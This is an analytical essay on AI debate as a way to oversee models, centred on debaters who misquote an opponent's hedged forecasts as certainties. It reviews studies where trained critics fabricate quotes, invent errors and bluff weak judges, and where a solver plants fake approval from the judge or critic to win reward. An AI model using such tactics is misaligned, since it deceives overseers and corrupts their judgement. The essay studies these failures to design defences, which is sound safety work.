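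Judges who named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the manipulation may therefore protect a judge. But judges answered the questions after giving their verdicts, so some may have rejected a debater for other reasons and called that debater biased afterwards.

Judges who named the manipulated side were also no more accurate about the culprit, at 52% compared with 51%. This is expected because the manipulated debater was right in half of the debates, so judges who turned against that debater would reject a correct accusation as often as a false one.

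Judges who rated themselves as more familiar with identifying biases and rhetoric were, on the whole, no less likely to choose the manipulated side. Experience of judging or taking part in debates did not reliably protect them either. These self-ratings may be a poor measure of skill. But the result is also plausible, because someone who knows what a straw man is may not think to check for one while reading about a stolen necklace.

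Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. If anything, more confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side.

Judges whose written reasons relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks in a carpet, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. Part of that gap arose because the two easiest stories had most of the physical evidence. But relying on physical evidence gave no apparent protection against manipulation. When one debater was manipulating, these judges sided with that debater in 31 of 45 cases, about as often as other judges did.

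### Speaking first and speaking last

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

The apparent effect of speaking order in these comparisons could be a difference in difficulty between stories, because there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story. Liu and colleagues regard the comparisons as free of confounding because the culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Votes from a website where people had read the full stories offer a partial check. Readers there judged the culprit guilty by 1,463 votes to 314 in a story about a missing quarterback and by 1,161 to 156 in one about a stolen trophy, so the two were about equally easy.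 Among the judges who explained their verdicts, 72% were right in the quarterback debates, where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% in the trophy debates, where the accuser spoke second. This favours a real effect of order, though the debates may have conveyed one story's clues better than the other's.

Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because their earlier work suggested that taking turns favours the second speaker. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, whether the debater with the correct answer went first affected GPT-4o's judgments more than those of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

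It is therefore unclear when B should make the misstatement. If judges favour the first account they hear, B gains by saying early that A "predicted" a June opening, but A then has time to correct it. If judges favour the last account, B should wait until A can no longer reply. Experimenters can balance out a general preference for earlier or later arguments by running each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with the order in which arguments appeared, but this would not let A answer a misstatement made after its final turn.

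### What an opponent adds

Researchers usually test whether an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time in debates between people and 74% of the time with a single human consultant. Consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of their sessions.

Earlier, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had tested debates of one and two turns on similar reading questions and found that they did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Their judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and a debater had at most one chance to rebut the other. Michael and colleagues instead hid the story completely and let the judge prolong the debate, so debaters always had to expect another reply. Khan and colleagues also hid the story in their 2024 experiments. They found that debates between strong models helped weaker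 judges, and that human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues included questions for which the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. On those questions, debate did not consistently lead to more accurate answers than letting the judge answer without it.

Hiding the text matters because the judge then depends on what the speakers choose to reveal. A consultant can leave out the passage that decides the question, but if a debater leaves it out, the opponent can quote it. When the judge can already see the whole text, an opponent has less to add, and both debaters can confuse the judge.

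An opponent also changes how much a judge can infer from a bare claim. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, even though the two debaters together quoted slightly less of the story per round than a consultant did and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more reliable when an opponent had the chance to refute it and did not. If A corrects B, the judge learns what the March forecast said, but if A is short of words and lets the accusation pass, the judge may reasonably take the silence as an admission.

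Debate therefore helps judges only if the opponent answers the other side's arguments. When GPT-4 took the place of the human speakers, the advantage of debate disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Judges rated GPT-4's engagement with its opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people. GPT-4 was also bad at misleading judges, who did better when it argued for the wrong answer in a consultancy (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Today's models argue far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, which should make them more useful as opponents but also more likely to mislead judges as consultants.

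### Confidence after debate and after consultancy

When judges may be misled, how sure they become matters as well as which answer wins. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* measured both. People with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after talking to one GPT-4o consultant or watching two GPT-4o debaters. Each format had 448 sessions, and judges could ask questions in both.

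| Measure | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Judges were overconfident at first, so they scored slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Debate improved their score to slightly below 0.25. Consultancy barely changed their accuracy but made their stated confidence a much worse guide to whether they were right.

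Judges who heard only a consultant's side often gave up a right answer, which the average does not show. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% of judges still had the right answer at the end. When the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% switched to the right answer, so judges could tell a good case from a bad one to some extent. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9% of all consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, the two procedures did not differ clearly.

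The comparison is somewhat unfair to consultancy. All 68 judges did their consultancies first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them back for the debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. Brier scores beforehand were almost the same in both settings, so the debate judges did not start out better calibrated, but they may have learned faster from what they read.

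Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having each person judge only once. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a significant improvement, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Final accuracy differed by nine points, which could easily be chance with about a hundred people per condition on average. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that debate improved accuracy than that debate works better than consultancy.

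Judges who read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same subject were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% before the debate, which was not significantly different from guessing. Some of what people learn from a debate may carry over to related questions. If so, false beliefs might too, and a judge who wrongly accepts that A's prediction failed could go on to distrust A about something else.

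In these debates, unlike the detective ones, confident judges were right more often. Of all judges who had just read a debate on the question they were judging, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Perhaps confidence is a good guide to accuracy unless someone is exploiting the judge's habits, but this is only a guess because the tasks differ in so many other ways.

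### AI judges

The results for AI judges were much more mixed. Carro and colleagues asked several models to answer a question before and after reading a debate about it.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

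Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Gemma's accuracy fell to no better than chance. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so there were few wrong answers for a debate to correct and many right ones it could change. None of these models is among the most capable now, but debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters, so the losses still matter.

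The researchers also instructed models to begin with a true or a false general belief about the subject. Under debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Under consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. Hearing both sides seems to have let the model find support for whatever it already believed. If so, an opponent protects a judge mainly when the judge starts out right. A model like this that already doubts A might accept B's account of the forecast and treat A's correction as an excuse.

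This doesn't hold for every AI judge. With the same false starting beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o judges role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

### Misrepresentation among the judges' mistakes

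If honest debaters often lost because their opponents misstated their claims, some trace of this should appear in records of debates that the judge got wrong. Michael and colleagues gave each human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict one or more labels for what caused it. They had no label for misrepresenting an opponent. The closest case they describe is a debate in which the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest debater had lied.

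Such misstatements could still have contributed to errors that were attributed to other causes. In 38% of the mistaken debates, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and an overlooked correction would count as a missed argument. In 21%, a debater had failed to respond to the other side. In 25%, the judge stopped after the first round, before either debater had responded to the other. In consultancies, the most common cause, at 52%, was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A consultant who reported the engineers' "30%" as a promise would fit that description well.

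These percentages are based on only about 25 mistakes, since judges were 84% accurate in 154 debates. The researchers also labelled only the wrong verdicts, so the count leaves out cases where a debater misquoted an opponent and the judge saw through it, or where the debater with the right answer misquoted the other and won. The missing label is therefore weak evidence about how often debaters do this or how often it works.

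### Average accuracy and a single tactic

All of these experiments used questions with fixed answers, such as who took the trophy, what happened in a story, or whether a claim about a virus is true. Debaters on such questions rarely have a reason to state a probability, so their opponents rarely have a chance to restate an uncertain claim as a categorical one. The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues did give probabilities, but these were their own estimates, which nobody was trying to misrepresent.

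The COVID-19 claims come closest to testing this, because medical findings are often hedged. One claim was that men "often" have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure, and a debater could easily attack it as if it said "always". But the researchers didn't record whether debaters kept such words. They also excluded claims whose truth depended on the date, which would have removed most forecasts.

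Even in an experiment that included forecasts, measuring only average accuracy could hide the problem. Suppose that judges are right in 60% of consultancies and 70% of debates. Suppose also that in one debate in twenty, the debater with the wrong answer restates an opponent's forecast as a certainty, which lowers the judge's accuracy in those debates by 20 points. Average accuracy in debates would fall only to 69%. With 448 debates, the standard error is about two points, so researchers would be unlikely to notice the drop. Debate would still look clearly better than consultancy, even though the tactic was highly effective when used. If training made the tactic more common, average accuracy would fall further.

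If only the debater with the wrong answer manipulated the judge, the 8.6 points that manipulation gained could cancel most of the ten or so points by which debate beat consultancy in the better results. But in a debate between two copies of the same model, both can use jargon, length or fallacies, and the effects on accuracy may largely offset each other.

Categorical restatement may not cancel out in this way, because it only works against a debater who expresses uncertainty. If the debater with the right answer hedges more, that debater will be the target more often, and the tactic will push verdicts towards wrong answers even when both sides are equally willing to use it. None of these experiments recorded which side hedged more.

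## When training would reward the misstatement

A model can learn categorical restatement without intending to mislead anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee found that language models drop limits from careful claims when summarising, so a debater would probably turn a "30%" into a "will" now and then by accident. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward than its other attempts. If judges side with B slightly more often after these accidents, training will make B restate claims this way more often.

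Let *g* be the amount by which the misstatement raises B's chance of winning if it passes. Let *l* be the amount by which it lowers that chance if A exposes it and the judge punishes B, and let *q* be the probability that this happens. On average, the misstatement changes B's chance of winning by

(1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*,

which is positive whenever *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *g* is 0.10, *l* is 0.15 and *q* is 0.30. B's average gain is then 0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The misstatement would stop helping B only if *q* rose to 0.40.

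Nobody has measured these quantities for this tactic, and the threshold depends heavily on how severely judges punish it. Younis's readers trusted a speaker less after a misrepresentation, but their choice of charity hardly changed. If debate judges react the same way and *l* is only 0.02, training would reward the misstatement unless B is caught more than 83% of the time. If judges treat it as a serious offence and *l* is 0.50, a 17% chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

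A gain of 2.5 points would be hard for researchers to notice. If B normally wins half of its debates, they would need about 3,200 debates with the misstatement and 3,200 without it for the gain to be twice its standard error. But training can reinforce the misstatement even if researchers haven't detected the gain, because each update shifts the model a little towards whatever won, and a small average advantage can add up over a long run.

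*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) says that before relying on debate training, a developer would have to show, among other things, that no dishonest answer earns more reward than an honest one when both debaters play as well as they can. Restating an uncertain claim as a categorical one violates this requirement whenever *q* is below the threshold. The 2018 argument that lies are easier to refute than to tell is in effect a prediction that *q* will be high.

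### What a correction costs

B's accusation about the battery plant takes 25 words. A full answer might be: "I did not predict a June opening. My March analysis gave it a 30% chance, so I thought it more likely that the plant would stay shut. That is what happened. One outcome cannot show that the estimate was badly calibrated, but this one counts slightly in its favour." That answer takes 49 words, about half of a 100-word turn.

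B therefore recovers part of its loss even when A exposes the misstatement. Suppose the space A loses weakens A's main case enough to return 5 points to B. In the illustration, B's loss from exposure then falls from 15 points to 10, the threshold rises from 40% to 50%, and B's average gain rises from 2.5 points to 4.

A could also just write, "The March analysis gave June a 30% chance." That may be enough, because 30% is below 50% and June turned out to be wrong. If A had given June an 80% chance, the short reply would help much less, because A would have to explain that one in five such forecasts should fail, and a judge may take that for an excuse.

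### Debaters who learned to quote

Researchers have trained debaters against a judge only a few times. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was an early success. It used questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The researchers trained one version of a small Llama 3 model as a debater and another as a consultant. For the judge, they first trained GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts, partly because the standard version agreed with a consultant 72% of the time.

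At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each speech to the end and trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in its side. If one speech had kept an opponent's "probably" and the other had dropped it, the model would have been trained to prefer whichever speech made the judge more confident.

The debaters mostly learned something more useful than that. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start of this training, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when judging them. Consultants seemed to quote less as training went on, and the judge became no more accurate with them. The consultants' methods also carried over poorly to another judge. Across versions of the model, success with the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants,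 which suggests the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

Replies seemed to matter little, though. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when it read two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Its verdicts were equally accurate in debates with only one speech each, which left no room for replies. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues found something similar without training the debaters. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing later rebuttals hardly changed the judge's scores. They add that rebuttals may still be valuable in training. A judge who pays little attention to replies may also miss A's correction, which would keep *q* low.

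In an example debate from Arnesen and colleagues, each trained debater begins its second speech by accusing the other of a "misinterpretation" of a character's words. One transcript doesn't show that debaters do this habitually, but if they learned to make this accusation in every debate, a judge would have little reason to take it seriously when A made it truthfully.

### A critic and a weaker judge

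The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows more about what critics learn. In it, Bob criticised Alice's solutions to mathematics problems before a weaker judge. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model without Bob, so the judge read only Alice's solution. They also trained it with an answer key in place of the judge. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure how well Alice and the judge performed.

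Without Bob, the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and Alice kept her best accuracy. Her peak accuracy was 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training with the answer key. Bob raised the peak by only two points, but the stability is more important in practice, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training.

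Without an opponent, Alice learned to sound certain and to write remarks that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. The judge accepted one solution in which she gave a wrong answer, reported that "Bob can't find flaws" and added "Confident. I'm right." *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar failure in models that train on their own verdicts without a reference answer. A consultant also has no opponent, so it has a strong incentive to overstate if the judge rewards it.

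Bob also changed during training. Early on he often conceded that Alice was right, and by the end he rarely did. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure of his role. Another told him to give the strongest evidence against Alice. He ended up behaving the same under both, because his reward was higher whenever the judge voted against her. He pointed out steps that she really had skipped, and he quibbled about the wording of the problems, which seldom won him a majority of the judge's votes.

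The judge could usually check what Bob said. In one example, Alice used an equation that holds when the first term of a sequence isn't zero, then handled the zero case separately. Bob told the judge she had contradicted her own logic. The judge worked through her solution, decided Bob had misunderstood it, and voted for Alice.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs. The researchers write that he "routinely fabricates direct quotes", and he also falsely said that Alice had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed. This is the closest these training experiments come to categorical restatement. Bob learned to misreport text the judge could see, because this judge didn't check. The researchers describe this behaviour but don't count how often it occurred or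 how often it won.

When Alice could give a rebuttal, the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics, and her accuracy rose almost to the level she had reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In the payoff model, a weaker judge lowers *q* and a rebuttal raises it. However, Alice's rebuttals also came to include bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. With the standard judge, preliminary tests showed no benefit from the rebuttal.

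The researchers also instructed the players to cheat. When they told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because that was the easier way to win. When they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. If Alice's solution is right, Bob has no honest way to win, so training gives him no reason to stop.

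### Limits on length

These results depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that, in preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty for going over. All three prevented the collapse, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers now think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless something restrains them.

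Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may leave a critic who has found a subtle error without enough room to explain it. The limits would not stop B's accusation, which needs only half of the 50 words, but they would make it harder for A to answer. Limits that stop critics from winning by length may therefore help a critic win by leaving out a number.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a less successful experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections and exploited the judge more as training went on.

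Several differences might explain this. The model that Wells and colleagues used, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of their easier problems, and their judge could already tell most right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly a page of text. Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems, so Alice made more mistakes for Bob to find. A critic who faces mostly correct solutions and earns reward only when the judge rejects them has to invent objections. If this is the main reason, B would have the most incentive to misstate A's forecasts when A's analysis was sound. We can't be sure, because the experiments differed in so many ways.

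### Whether the critic's honesty matters

In their post, Kenton and colleagues argue that we need not worry too much about Bob, because after training they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and say that his lying does not by itself mean the protocol has failed. They judge the protocol by whether his attacks make Alice's first answers more correct.

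This argument works well in mathematics. False objections lower Alice's reward somewhat, but a correct solution is still easier to defend than a wrong one, so she should keep trying to be correct. In both teams' experiments, her accuracy rose even though the critic behaved badly.

This argument is weaker for forecasts, because Alice's first answer would include her probabilities. If Bob keeps winning by misquoting them, she can avoid the attack by writing them differently, and those changes would remain after training, when Bob is gone.

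### Why an honest debater might stop hedging

Suppose A correctly believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and can write either "80%" or "will". Suppose also that the judge grades A with the Brier score, where lower is better, and that B restates A's "80%" as "will" whenever the event doesn't happen.

| What A writes | Event happens | Event fails, A's correction succeeds | Event fails, B's version passes |
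|---|---|---|---|
| "80%" | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1 |
| "will" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If B never misstated anything, the honest number would average 0.16 and "will" would average 0.20, so A should write "80%". If B's version always passes, the honest number averages

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.232,

and "will" still averages 0.20. A now does better by overstating. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it rewards honesty only if the judge applies it to the probability that A actually gave. B leaves A's successes alone and exaggerates the failures, so the hedge costs A a little whenever the event happens and earns nothing when it doesn't.

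More generally, if the true probability is *p* (above 50%) and A's correction succeeds with probability *q*, honesty is the better policy only if *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). For an 80% forecast, A must succeed more than about 44% of the time.

A low probability is easier to misstate. If A gives the plant a 30% chance of opening and B picks whichever categorical version makes A look wrong, A must correct B successfully 89% of the time before training rewards the honest estimate more than writing that the plant "will stay shut". If A instead writes that there is a 70% chance that the plant will stay shut, the figure falls to 41%, because B has nothing to misstate when the plant does stay shut. An honest debater might therefore first learn to give the probability of the more likely outcome, which loses no information. It would learn to drop the number later, if B still got away with the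 misstatement too often.

This calculation leaves out two effects. B may lose trust when caught, which would help A. The judge may also prefer confident speakers, which would push A further towards overstating. If the judge disliked hedges as much as some judges in the EMBER test did, A might stop hedging even if nobody misquoted it.

An honest opponent, by contrast, gives A a reason to hedge. If A writes "will" when it believes an event is 80% likely, B can accurately point out that the evidence doesn't justify certainty. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, catching unjustified claims was one of Bob's two main strategies and the one that the judge found convincing. A might learn to hedge when B attacks overconfidence and to stop hedging when B misquotes hedges. B gains more from attacking overconfidence if the judge reads the original wording. If the judge relies on B's account,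 misquotation works as well, and A at least gets full credit for "will" when the event happens.

A could also use words such as "could", which give B no number to delete, or avoid forecasts and argue only from settled facts. Either would protect A but make the debate less informative. None of these training experiments measured how often debaters hedged, so we don't know which of these habits, if any, a model would learn.

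### Forecasts and contested evidence

The tasks in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues have answers that anyone with the key can check, and the researchers warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments on subjective questions. A categorical restatement is easier to check than a proof, because the judge only has to look at whether A wrote "30%". But the forecast must be in the transcript, and the judge must see a reason to look. A judge of mathematics reads Alice's solution closely because the verdict depends on it, whereas a judge of car sales may know about an old forecast for one plant only from B's description.

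What a debater could learn instead also matters. Alice could win honestly by getting better at mathematics. When the evidence is contested or the outcome is years away, further study may not make either side much easier to defend, and debaters may only be able to improve at persuasion. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improved a judge's verdicts on programming and puzzle tasks only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. With judges who checked what the critics said, critics met that condition in three of the five pairings of models and tasks. On a question about next year's car sales, perhaps no debater would have that advantage over the judge.

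Persuasive tricks may also carry over to new questions more easily than knowledge does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the model that learned from the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems, while the model that learned from the judge lost much less of its reward. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are specific to the problem. The misstatement "A predicted it and was wrong" works the same way for battery plants, elections and drug trials, so a debater who had learned it on a few questions could use it on all of them.

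In prover-estimator debate, the variant that Buhl and colleagues have in mind for their safety argument, Alice breaks her case into smaller claims and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice doesn't give these probabilities herself, so Bob can't delete them from her claims, although he can still misreport a forecast that she cites. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou implemented this protocol with reinforcement learning on long texts with checkable answers. They describe misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

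For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a stronger judge that takes no part in the training. This would expose tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but it might not expose categorical restatement. If the stronger judge also calls a forecast wrong whenever the less likely outcome occurs, it would agree with the weaker judge that A's prediction had failed.

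## Preparing judges to notice the misstatement

If judges notice B's misstatement often enough and penalize B for it, training will stop rewarding it. Judges might notice it more often if they followed a fixed routine whenever a debater says that someone's prediction failed.

Suppose the plant stayed shut through June, and B says in July that A "predicted that the plant would open by June". Before deciding whether this counts against A, the judge finds A's March analysis and copies out the forecast with its probability, deadline and any conditions. A gave a 30% chance of an opening by June and attached no conditions. June is over, so the judge can grade the forecast by asking how surprising the outcome was, given the stated probability. A had put the chance of the plant staying shut at 70%, so the outcome was no surprise and gives the judge no reason to trust A less. The judge adjusts trust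 only after these steps, and may trust B less for misreporting the forecast.

The order matters because a judge who has already marked A down may not fully reverse that after finding the 30%. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007), a study of how trial judges decide cases, describes an experiment in which a preposterous $10 million demand at a settlement conference still influenced the damages that judges awarded.

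Sometimes the judge can't find the original wording, especially in consultancy. Suppose the judge thinks A was equally likely to have written "30%" or "will". Under the assumptions used earlier, an informed A would see the plant stay shut 70% of the time after writing "30%" and 5% of the time after writing "will", which averages 37.5%. For an uninformed A, the figure is 50%. If the plant stays shut, the judge's trust in A should therefore fall from 50% to 43%, whereas accepting B's version would lower it to 9%.

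### Judges who check and judges who summarise

The best evidence that checking matters comes from AI judges. Elasky and colleagues had a model solve 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with each solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, there was no critic, and the first model defended its solution. The judge could always see the problem and the solution, and no model had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

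The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything scores badly, even if most solutions are correct. The table also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own, such as tracing the program through an example.

| Debater and judge | Score change from consultancy to debate | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
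|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programs) | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programs) | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statements as if they were testimony.

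Because these two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether more checking alone would have helped the last two judges. There were also only five pairings, and an AI reviewer, Claude Opus, decided what counted as checking, with no human reviewing its labels. Checking alone should still help with a misquoted forecast, because a judge who has access to what A wrote can find out whether A wrote "30%" without relying on a more knowledgeable debater.

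Judges can also appear to check a claim without doing so. In one debate, a program gave the wrong answer when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table in which the program treated zero as a special case, which it did not. The judge also rebutted a distorted version of an earlier objection, then approved the program with 99% confidence. Similarly, a judge could write "I have reviewed the March analysis" without having found the number. Requiring the judge to copy A's sentence word for word would be safer, since software can then confirm that the sentence exists.

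In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. But those judges had the whole solution in front of them. A judge who has never seen the March analysis may learn about the 30% only from A, so A's reply to B could still be useful.

When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the judge's score rose from 69 to 81 in consultancy but stayed at about 83 in debate. Preparing the judge may likewise matter more in consultancy, where no opponent will point out what the consultant left out.

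### Prompts, rubrics and training for AI judges

The simplest way to prepare an AI judge is to change its instructions, but the same change can help one judge and harm another. The original prompt for programming problems included instructions to work through an example, treat the solver's defence as biased, demand a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards approval when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed all four. Qwen3.5-35B's consultancy score rose from 69 to 77, while its debate score hardly changed. The debate score of gpt-oss-20B fell from 79 to 73, perhaps partly because it more often gave its verdict in a format the software couldn't read.

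The researchers had tried the shorter prompt because Qwen3.5-35B sometimes invented faults. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, citing a bug that the program's previous line prevented. The instruction to build its own test seems to have encouraged these inventions. A judge told to look for misquoted forecasts might similarly attribute to A a probability that A never gave.

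Elasky and colleagues suggest asking judges to compare the two sides' accounts and name the check that would best distinguish them. For a failed prediction, the prompt could ask the judge for A's sentence, B's report of it, and any number, date or condition that the report leaves out. They did not test this kind of prompt, and their results suggest trying it on each judge model before relying on it.

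A rubric, or list of criteria for grading a debate, also needs to mention the misstatement explicitly. Liu and colleagues had an AI judge grade their detective debates with a rubric adapted from competitive debate, and they regenerated any debate in which either side failed. Every debate with deliberate fallacies had therefore passed before people saw it. The rubric was meant to ensure good debates, not to catch fallacies, but these results show that a debate can pass a general test of quality and still contain a straw man.

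Instructions may also fail to stop some AI judges from penalizing hedged answers. A developer could instead fine-tune the judge, or train it further, on chosen examples. Some could be pairs of debates that differ only in an added "I'm not sure" and should get the same verdict. In other pairs, B would quote A's 30% in one debate and change it to "will" in the other, and the judge should reach the same view of A's forecast in both. The correct labels would have to be based on A's original wording. If the developer trained the judge to imitate human verdicts instead, the judge might learn people's habit of calling a 30% forecast right or wrong.

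### What helps human judges

Warning judges about the fallacy in advance is easy but probably has little effect. In the detective debates, judges who were familiar with biases were not clearly better protected. Researchers at the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US government, reviewed earlier attempts to reduce bias and concluded that just telling people about biases was the least effective method. Teaching people how to avoid an error worked better. A repeat of the detective debates could test a warning by giving it to half of the judges beforehand.

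Guthrie and colleagues argue that trial judges decide mostly by intuition, which they sometimes override by deliberating, and that a checklist can prompt them to deliberate at each step. They cite a medical study in which an online reminder system reduced the share of unsafe diagnostic assessments from 45.2% to 32.7%. They only propose checklists for courts, and they warn that judges may follow them mechanically or consider only a few of the items. A debate judge could likewise find the 30%, tick a box and still treat the forecast as a failure. Liu and colleagues also recommend that judges assess evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments before deciding, but have not tested this.

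Training in probability is better supported by evidence. In four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to a training course or to no training. The course took about an hour at most and covered how often similar events had happened before, how to update a forecast on new evidence, and common biases. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters', depending on the year. Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that the training improved both calibration and resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

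These people were making their own forecasts, not judging arguments about someone else's forecasts. The training should help a judge who has found A's 30% see that a closed plant is unsurprising, but it gives the judge no particular reason to look for the number when B has left it out.

Experience alone may not help much. Forecasters who had taken part in an earlier tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, and Guthrie and colleagues found that longer-serving judges did no better on a short test of reflective thinking. They explain that intuition improves with quick, accurate feedback. Tennis players get this feedback as soon as the ball lands, but emergency room doctors seldom learn what happened to their patients later. Trial judges are more like the doctors, because few of their decisions are appealed and appeals can take years.

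Debate judges have the same problem if the question is about next year's car sales, but they don't have to wait a year to find out whether B quoted A correctly. Trainers could plant misstatements in practice debates and show judges right afterwards which ones they had missed. Liu and colleagues gave their judges a practice round with immediate feedback, and manipulation still affected verdicts in the main debate. However, they gave only one practice round and avoided mentioning bias beforehand.

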